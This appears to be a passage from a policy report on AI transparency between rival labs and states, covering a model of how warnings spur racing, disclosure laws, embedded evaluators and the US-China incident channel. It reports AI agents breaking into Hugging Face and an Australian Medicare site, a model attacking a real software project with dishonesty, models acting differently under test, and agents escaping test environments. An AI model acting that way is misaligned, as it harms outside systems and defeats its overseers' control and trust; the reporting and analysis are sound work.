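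None of this proves that the warning made Chinese developers work faster. They were already trying to catch up, and they had other reasons to distrust Anthropic, whose chief executive supports keeping advanced chips out of China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who felt there was "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu's reasons were that other companies would keep building such models anyway and that Anthropic should not control the most advanced AI.

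### How a true warning can speed up a rival

Ding's model, published in November 2026, explains how a warning about danger could have this effect even if it contained nothing about the sender's progress. The model has two laboratories, one that might send a warning and its rival, and works in four steps.

First, the sender tests its own system and may find proof of a dangerous capability. A laboratory is advanced if it has reached a milestone but its rival could still catch up. Advanced laboratories make such findings more often, so a finding is also evidence of progress. Let q be the probability that a laboratory with such a finding is advanced.

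The sender then decides whether to publish. Publishing brings a reward b, which includes the benefit of preventing an accident and any outside payment or publicity. It also takes work, such as checking the finding and removing details that would help attackers. If the rival speeds up as a result, the sender loses a further amount K, which is larger for an advanced laboratory because it has a more valuable lead to lose.

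If the sender publishes, defenders see the proof and fix the flaw. Finally, the rival decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up. Proof of danger makes speeding up less attractive, since the rival would suffer in an accident too. But if the sender is advanced, the rival gains more from catching up. It speeds up only if it puts the chance that the sender is advanced at u or higher.

Suppose q is 0.6, u is 0.4, and K is 1 for a less advanced laboratory and 2 for an advanced one. Let the cost of publishing be anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and let x be the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning. A laboratory publishes if its cost is below b − Kx, so the share that publish is

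(b − Kx) / 10

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 laboratories with dangerous findings, 600 are advanced, and the reward for publishing is 1.4. If the rival never reacted, 14% of each kind would publish, so 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. The rival would then want to speed up after every warning. But if it always did, no advanced laboratory would publish, because the loss of 2 from being pursued would exceed the reward, and the rival would be chasing only laboratories that were not ahead.

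The only stable outcome lies between these extremes. The rival must speed up just often enough that 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, a share that leaves it indifferent between speeding up and not. That happens when x equals b divided by 2.8. If the reward is 2.8 or more, the rival speeds up after every warning.

| Reward | Advanced laboratories that warn (of 600) | Others that warn (of 400) | Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | Chance of pursuit after a warning |
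|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 24 | 36 | 40% | 50% |
| 2.1 | 36 | 54 | 40% | 75% |
| 2.8 | 48 | 72 | 40% | 100% |

Raising the reward from 1.4 to 2.1 increases the number of warnings by half, from 60 to 90, but more than doubles the expected number of times the rival speeds up, from 30 to about 68. The rival's belief stays at 0.4, so an official who checked only the quality of published warnings would see no sign of the faster race. The belief stays exactly constant only if there is a single rival with a known threshold. If speeding up is more of a burden for some rivals than for others, their belief rises a little with the reward.

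In the example, a law that forced every laboratory to publish its dangerous findings would make this problem worse. The rival would know that 60% of warnings came from advanced laboratories, well above its 40% threshold for speeding up, so it would speed up after every warning. When publishing is voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often, so each warning is weaker evidence that the sender is ahead.

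### Accidents, subsidies and confidential reports

A warning makes the world safer if the protection it brings outweighs the danger that the pursuit adds. In Ding's numerical example, defenders' repairs lower the chance of an accident by three percentage points and a rival that speeds up raises it by four, so a warning lowers the risk only if the chance of pursuit is below 75%. On average, each warning in the table above lowers the risk by one percentage point at a reward of 1.4, leaves it unchanged at 2.1, and raises it by one point at 2.8.

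A modest subsidy can still help. In the table's example, a reward of 1.05 is safest when both the number of warnings and the effect of each are counted. If a laboratory's own interest in preventing an accident is worth 0.75, the best subsidy is 0.3, and anything above 1.35 makes public warnings worse than no warnings. If its own interest is worth 1.05 or more, any subsidy increases the risk.

Ding also proves that without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident. A laboratory that gains from a warning only by preventing an accident will not publish if it expects the harm from its rival's reaction to outweigh the benefit of the repairs. This result may not hold if the laboratory also gains publicity or customers, so Altman's charge is more relevant to it than to whether the flaws were real. If Anthropic expected commercial benefits, its willingness to publish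 is no longer evidence that the warning made an accident less likely. The result also fails if a warning protects mainly the sender's own customers while a faster race endangers everyone else.

Laboratories can warn defenders without alerting the rival by reporting confidentially. In the table's example, suppose a public warning has a reward of 1.4 and a confidential report has a reward of 1.2, which is lower because the report reaches fewer defenders. About half of the advanced laboratories that report then do so confidentially, while the less advanced ones all report publicly. The chance of pursuit after a public warning falls from 50% to 10%, and the number of laboratories reporting either way rises from 60 to about 124. The rival's belief about those that warn publicly stays at 0.4, because if it fell any lower, the rival would stop reacting and no laboratory would need to report confidentially.

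These gains depend on confidential reports never leaking. The model also assumes that an accident would harm both laboratories and that a warning proves a danger without revealing how well the system performs. Anthropic's announcement did not meet that last condition because it published the system's scores. Rivals could judge Anthropic's progress from those scores instead of guessing from the flaws it had found.

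### What the public part of the warning added

Anthropic and American officials gave public and private warnings at the same time. Developers privately received details of flaws so that they could fix them. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a private meeting of bank chiefs on 7 April. The public announcement was largely unnecessary for these defenders, since a developer with a good bug report does not need to know how often Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6. Competitors would very much want that information.

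But private reports could reach only the people Anthropic chose to contact. In May, Anthropic reported that Project Glasswing had prompted many organisations to search their software with models that anyone could buy. Governments might have reacted more slowly without public pressure, although Anthropic was already talking to American officials. Sceptics would have had a better reason to dismiss the warning as marketing if Anthropic had left out the test scores.

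A secret shared among more than 50 organisations would also have been hard to keep. One Chinese commentator whom ChinaTalk translated in April already cited leaked internal documents describing a new class of Anthropic model, larger than any the company sold. A leak would have alerted rivals anyway, without giving other defenders any guidance.

Combining a public warning with private help was bad for China. Its officials learned that an American company had a powerful tool for attacking software, but Chinese defenders could not use it. Anthropic had reasons to refuse them access, since the tool would also help Chinese hackers. It could, with much less risk, report individual flaws in Chinese software to the companies that make it. Chinese users, like anyone else, can also install corrected versions of open-source programs. But by Garrity's count, fewer than a tenth of Anthropic's open-source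 findings had reached a developer after nearly five months, because people had to check each one first.

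## AI developers' statements about their own systems

The most capable AI models belong to private companies, so a government that wants to tell another what they can do depends largely on what the companies tell it. By contrast, governments own the missiles they negotiate over. Soviet diplomats at the SALT talks knew little about their own side's weapons, but the defence ministry could have told them. With AI, the people who know may work outside the state and may choose for themselves what to reveal and when, as Anthropic did when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

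### What developers publish and what the law requires

Frontier developers usually publish a model report, also called a system card, that gives test results and known risks for each new model. They also publish safety frameworks, which say in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find one. Some publish an incident report after a serious failure. Outsiders supply part of the evidence. OpenAI has supported independent tests of models before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods.

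The European Union's AI Act made some disclosure mandatory in August 2025. Developers of the largest models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that sets out these duties in more detail. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and must report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Most of this information goes to officials, not the public. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

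California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of catastrophic risks with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes developers' statements about it more credible. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

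California can pass incident reports to the federal government, which otherwise relies mainly on developers volunteering for the review that President Trump set up in June 2026. Neither law requires a company to publish how fast its research is moving, let outsiders work in its offices, or warn the owner of a computer system that the company's model has broken into.

### Promises kept and half kept

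Before these laws, governments relied on companies' promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Some missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft ready.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on promises that the American government began collecting in 2023. On average, the companies earned just over half the available points. Eleven got zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have got zero.

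In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found this argument inadequate, even after seeing some unpublished material. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and there had been no reports of the model automating a field since its release.

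Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its report did not give readers good grounds to believe it. Wang and colleagues scored companies on whether they had disclosed something, without assessing whether the disclosure proved anything, so their scores would not have reflected this problem.

### Why an honest developer may get it wrong

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a model completes a task in 5% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably report a failure. The chance of at least one success rises to 40% with ten independent attempts and 92% with 50. All of these figures are true, but only the 92% matters to an attacker who can make 50 attempts. Better tools and instructions raise the figures further. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had relatively little time to test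 OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025 and expected that more effort would produce higher scores.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

Published results mostly describe models that the public can use, while companies run stronger ones internally for months. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise earlier, such as a model sabotaging its successor. The paper adds that many risks depend on the company's own controls, which testing a model cannot reveal.

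The speed of progress is even harder to state, and it is probably what a rival most wants to know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of test scores implied a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of it gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

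Suppose two states agreed to slow down once AI had doubled the pace of research. Based on these figures, an honest developer could report that it was either well past that threshold or far below it. Negotiators of the 1963 test-ban treaty had a similar problem with small tremors, but they could agree on what an explosion was.

Uncertainty also gives developers a choice in how they word their statements. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one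 indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but misled readers about how close that estimate was to two.

Google DeepMind's public statements are harder to reconcile. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the laboratory's October 2026 report of no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed a new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors)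 was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

Both statements could be true. Suppose a laboratory's models used to improve by ten points a year through human work alone. The remaining problems are harder, so human work now adds six points and AI adds four. AI is then a major factor, but progress has not sped up. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. A rival government can't tell which explanation is right, and a cautious one would plan for the more alarming possibility.

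### How three incidents became known

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that it had detected an intrusion, apparently by an AI agent acting on its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that its own models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI found out. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating a break-in on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials that had turned up, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

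OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). It took five days, which is fast, but the victim had already spoken publicly. By 30 July, the company had disclosed that an agent had reached four more services, according to Abdullahi's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI wrote in a later technical report that an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and that agents had already caused an outage inside the company in early July.

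Australia learned of the second case only when OpenAI reported it. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the site on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody read it until the next afternoon.

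The Australian government then had its own delays. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and officials worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

Prime Minister Albanese said the model had written files to the server. OpenAI's public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, so Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) judged his claim the least well supported part of the story. But OpenAI had told the agency in a private email on 10 September that the model created a small test file. Because OpenAI left this out of its public statement, outsiders doubted Albanese for two months, although he was right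 on this point. Neither side found evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

In the third case, a government body was running the test. The British AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, in July 2026 with internet access on and some safeguards off when the model attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October, reported no resulting harm. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The government had first-hand knowledge of the incident and did not have to rely on Anthropic's account, but it also had to explain its own decisions.

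Each of these incidents affected someone outside the company, who could notice it or had to be told. Hugging Face's records could show whether OpenAI's account was correct. If an agent misbehaves only on its developer's machines, nobody else has any records, so it is hard to estimate from the known cases how many others there were. OpenAI might never have connected the Medicare breach to its models if it had not reviewed old runs, and companies that search less thoroughly will find fewer incidents to report.

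The law may not cover incidents in which AI agents escape test environments. SB 53 mostly defines a critical incident by death, injury or catastrophe, although it also covers some models that deceive their developers to escape control. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, and so would not apply to models in testing. If they are right, developers' duty to report would be weakest for the models that caused the Hugging Face incident. The investigations could also make other companies slower to admit such incidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic face them partly because of what they disclosed.

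### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leading developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be accountable but could not publish everything, because some facts would help criminals and others, such as details of its training, were commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the facts and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks.

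Six METR employees work at Anthropic, which can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI can ask any of them to delay publication.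 Transluce and Apollo describe their terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), respectively, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on further requests | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
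| **What the company may redact** | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| **What evaluators may not publish** | No veto over conclusions | Results about internal-only models | Findings from talks with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |
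| **What they may reveal about limits** | Whether redactions affected important findings | Requests that OpenAI refused, and the effect of redactions | The effect of redactions and of refusals to confirm |

Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access on 12 September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who come. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, and this restriction matters most because such a model did much of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar problem, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it could not tell the public or a foreign government.

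For its November report, METR spent about six person-months at Anthropic and held some fifteen interviews. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR their best internal models for a study of whether AI agents might act against the companies using them. Apart from cuts marked in the text, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* left out nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may guard evidence about the speed of their research more closely than evidence about whether their AI agents might act against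 them, though two reports are too few to be sure.

Anthropic faced the transparency-security tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe, but with commercial rivals instead of military ones. The redactions protected its methods, but every competitor could learn from the published conclusion that Anthropic was probably moving twice as fast as before. If Ding's model is right, that news alone could make a close rival speed up.

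### From company reports to promises between states

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, AI developers asked for government work on tools to pace AI development. In September the leaders of frontier companies called for pacing the frontier themselves, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give them little weight in their decisions. The developers had good reason to involve governments, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, and no company can make a foreign competitor slow down.

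Better domestic reporting would help a government keep such a promise. A government cannot promise that its companies will stay below a limit if it learns only months later what they are running. The filings that California and the AI Office receive, especially those on internal models, are more useful for this purpose than anything the public sees.

A rival government has much less reason to be reassured. If an American evaluator confirmed that an American company had kept to a limit, a foreign government could doubt that the evaluator was independent of the United States, even if it was independent of the company. The foreign government would also have to take the redacted evidence on trust, and the report would cover only that company. Soviet officials who saw a closed American weapons laboratory in 1972 suspected that the work had moved to universities and private firms. A rival today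 could as easily suspect that a company's work had moved to a military project.

Evaluators from both countries could solve part of this problem by reading the evidence together and publishing only a yes or no. But Anthropic removed most of the important evidence from METR's report to keep it from competitors, so the company would be unlikely to show it to a competitor's government. An agreement would be more likely to work if it limited something inspectors could measure without reading a company's research, such as the amount of computing used in a training run.

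States could also start by promising to tell one another within a few days when a model from one country breaks into systems in another, much as Washington and Moscow have given notice of missile launches since 1988. The affected country could compare the notice with its own records, as Australia could have done in August if OpenAI had written when it first knew. It would still not learn of break-ins that neither side had noticed. The developer's government could keep the promise only if it required its companies to report such incidents quickly, even when nobody was hurt and the model was still in testing.

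## The United States and China in the 2026 AI dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. An AI incident has no obvious definition, unlike the missile launches that the United States and Russia announce to each other. By early December the American and Chinese governments had not publicly explained what counts as an AI incident, or who would send and receive the alerts.

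### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two delegations planned best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026).

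Officials from the two countries had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. At that meeting, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Specialists at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that diplomats and science officials had shaped those talks, but trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues for both sides.

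On 20 September, a few days before President Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as wanting the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI".

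The summit that week produced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) summarises the White House fact sheet describing them. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in a few sentences. China's foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026).

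Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
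| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| **Next meeting** | By November | In November |
| **Human control, after Shenzhen** | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence", even in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), which reported a speech in which Bessent had used the new term. The two governments evidently mean the same technology, so the difference is probably political. It could still cause confusion, because most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human. An official who read "SI incidents" that way might decide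 that the phrase didn't cover a break-in by an ordinary AI agent.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Xi raised AI there, but neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks the next day mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as the next round.

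### What an alert would contain

Bessent described the channel most fully in his 10 November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that either country could use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. The two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. By November each government was supposed to report its own side's failures, whereas the talks in May had been about keeping outsiders from misusing AI, which neither government could take as an admission about itself.

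In Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the channel would require the governments to name points of contact, agree on how to classify incidents and set emergency procedures. In the first hours of a crisis, these arrangements would help each side establish what had happened and whether the other had intended it.

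The choice of contacts can affect how quickly a warning is read. When OpenAI warned Australia about the Medicare breach, nobody read the email until the next afternoon. Bessent and He are finance and trade officials, but someone responding to an attack on a hospital's computers at night would need to reach a security team. The planned military memorandum adds another possible channel, and the two governments have not explained which one they would use for an incident involving a military AI system.

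Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant an alert and what each side would tell the other. An alert might contain only the fact that a model had escaped, or also the network addresses the model was using and the flaw it had exploited. A detailed alert would help defenders far more, but it would also give the recipient a method of attack. The public accounts do not mention any duty to keep such details secret, to help stop the model, or to refrain from retaliating while both sides investigate.

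LaRoche, an analyst who has commented on the proposal, warns that either country may misread the other's alerts if the two have no shared criteria for sending them. Suppose the United States reported 30 incidents in a year and China reported three. An American official could not tell from the totals whether Chinese models were better controlled, Chinese companies were looking less carefully, or Beijing had set a higher threshold for reporting.

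A missing alert could be just as confusing. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think there is an 80% chance that this was an accident. Without a channel for reporting accidents, they would learn little from Washington's silence. Suppose instead that a channel exists, and that Washington would report 75% of such accidents within a day but would also pass off 30% of deliberate attacks as accidents. An alert would raise the officials' estimate to 91%, and a day of silence would lower it to 59%. If Washington reported 95% of accidents within a day, silence would lower the estimate to 22%.

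As the channel becomes more reliable, a missed report will look more threatening, even when the government did not know. American officials would often depend on a company to tell them, and a company may take weeks, as OpenAI did with Australia. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel is easily achievable but told Lim and Kok that it lacked a role for the private sector. He also doubted that the two governments would use it well.

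Companies and governments may have a reason to withhold alerts, because an alert that an unreleased model has broken into a well-protected system also reveals that the sender has such a model. The confidential reports in Ding's model avoid this problem, but a confidential message between Washington and Beijing would still disclose the capability to a rival.

### A pledge with two wordings

Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two descriptions of the agreement on military AI from Bessent's 20 November interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

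These are very different promises. Suppose a general approves an air campaign and software then chooses 500 targets, which aircraft strike without human review. That would satisfy the second wording, since a human launched the operation, but it would break the first if choosing a target counts as a military decision. Even under the first wording, an officer who approved a target every 20 seconds would be "involved".

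Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting is broader and vaguer. It says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it does not mention the military. Beijing may regard that phrase as covering weapons. But when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the commitment. The Shenzhen pledge would be easier to rely on if China had described it too.

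Neither government has announced a way to check compliance with the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither had explained how it would work. Checking would be difficult even with inspectors, because the same drone may be able to wait for an officer's approval or attack without it, depending on its software settings. An army could show inspectors the first setting in peacetime and use the second in a war. Records of real operations would be better evidence, but they would also reveal how the army fights.

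The pledge is therefore a statement of intention that is easy to make. Each army may keep to it anyway, because commanders do not want their own weapons to start a battle by mistake. If so, the pledge only commits each side to what it would have done without it, and it will be weakest when a war moves so fast that waiting for a person to decide means losing.

### Copied outputs and a frozen lead

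The talks took place during a quarrel over whether Chinese companies were stealing American progress. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the outputs of American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to Lim and Kok, the agencies thought the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than saying Beijing had ordered it. China called the accusation "groundless".

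In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. An American company can see which questions an account has asked, but not what the customer later did with the answers. Outsiders therefore struggle to judge either the accusation or the denial.

The dispute also affects how each side judges the other's capabilities. If Chinese models are good mainly because of copying, their test scores overstate what Chinese laboratories could do alone, and cutting off access would slow those laboratories. If the laboratories did most of the work themselves, American officials who believe the accusation will underestimate them. Distillation also complicates joint testing, because evaluators, like distillers, send a rival's model many questions and record the answers.

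China's main suspicion is that the United States wants safety limits in order to stay ahead. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem, although he expected cooperation on some common interests.

American statements have given Beijing grounds for this view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" in a 12 September essay calling for a slowdown to improve safety. In the interview where he announced the military pledge, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American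 restrictions on AI chips were also straining relations around the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

A limit that stops both sides at their current level would preserve any existing lead. An American government might propose one because it sincerely feared an accident or only because it wanted to stay ahead, so Beijing cannot infer the motive from the proposal alone. An offer that restrained American companies more than Chinese ones would be better evidence of sincere fear, but Trump has ruled out any such offer. In an interview released on 8 November, he said he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position", as The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* reports.

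### Why each side thinks the other is talking

In May, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. In July, according to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. They also expected tighter American controls, which they thought would push Chinese firms to become more self-sufficient.

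In each explanation, the other side negotiates out of weakness. Both may be partly true, since the country that is ahead can fear losing its lead while the other fears what it has built. Bessent's claim is hard to test because American models have been ahead throughout, including when China joined the Geneva talks in 2024. If he is right, China will lose interest in the talks as it catches up, and the United States has a reason to hide how small its lead has become.

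Chinese officials have given other reasons. Guo said that two leading AI powers needed to work together on developing and governing the technology. After the September summit, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of using the dialogue to prevent the misuse of AI, as reported in The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). In his November speech, Bessent warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that cooperation might not solve every problem but that "none can be resolved without it". These diplomatic statements are no more binding than Bessent's, but they are consistent with one another.

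Two American critics, Dodge and Hochberg, argue that Beijing would use an agreement to cheat. This is a serious objection to a limit on AI development, because a side that secretly continued could gain a lead while the other paused. The objection is weaker against the incident channel, because neither side gives up research to receive alerts. A dishonest government could stay silent about an accident or describe an attack as an accident, but it can already do both.

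Sun argues for starting with the channel. He told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires both sides to acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities", but not to establish strategic trust first. The Soviet-American record partly supports him, since the agreement on launch notices outlasted the exchange of data on arsenals. But launch notices are easy to check, because the other side can see the launch. Many AI incidents would leave no trace outside the country where they began, so the recipient of a notice about one would still need some trust in the sender.

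Chen disagrees about the order, and thinks that the substance of the talks "will come only after mutual trust is built". The two views are compatible if the channel is used only to report accidents that the other country could detect itself, because a series of accurate alerts would give each side a reason to believe the next one. Neither man expects much from it soon, and Harjani predicts that it will hardly reduce competition, since companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

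### Telephones that nobody answered

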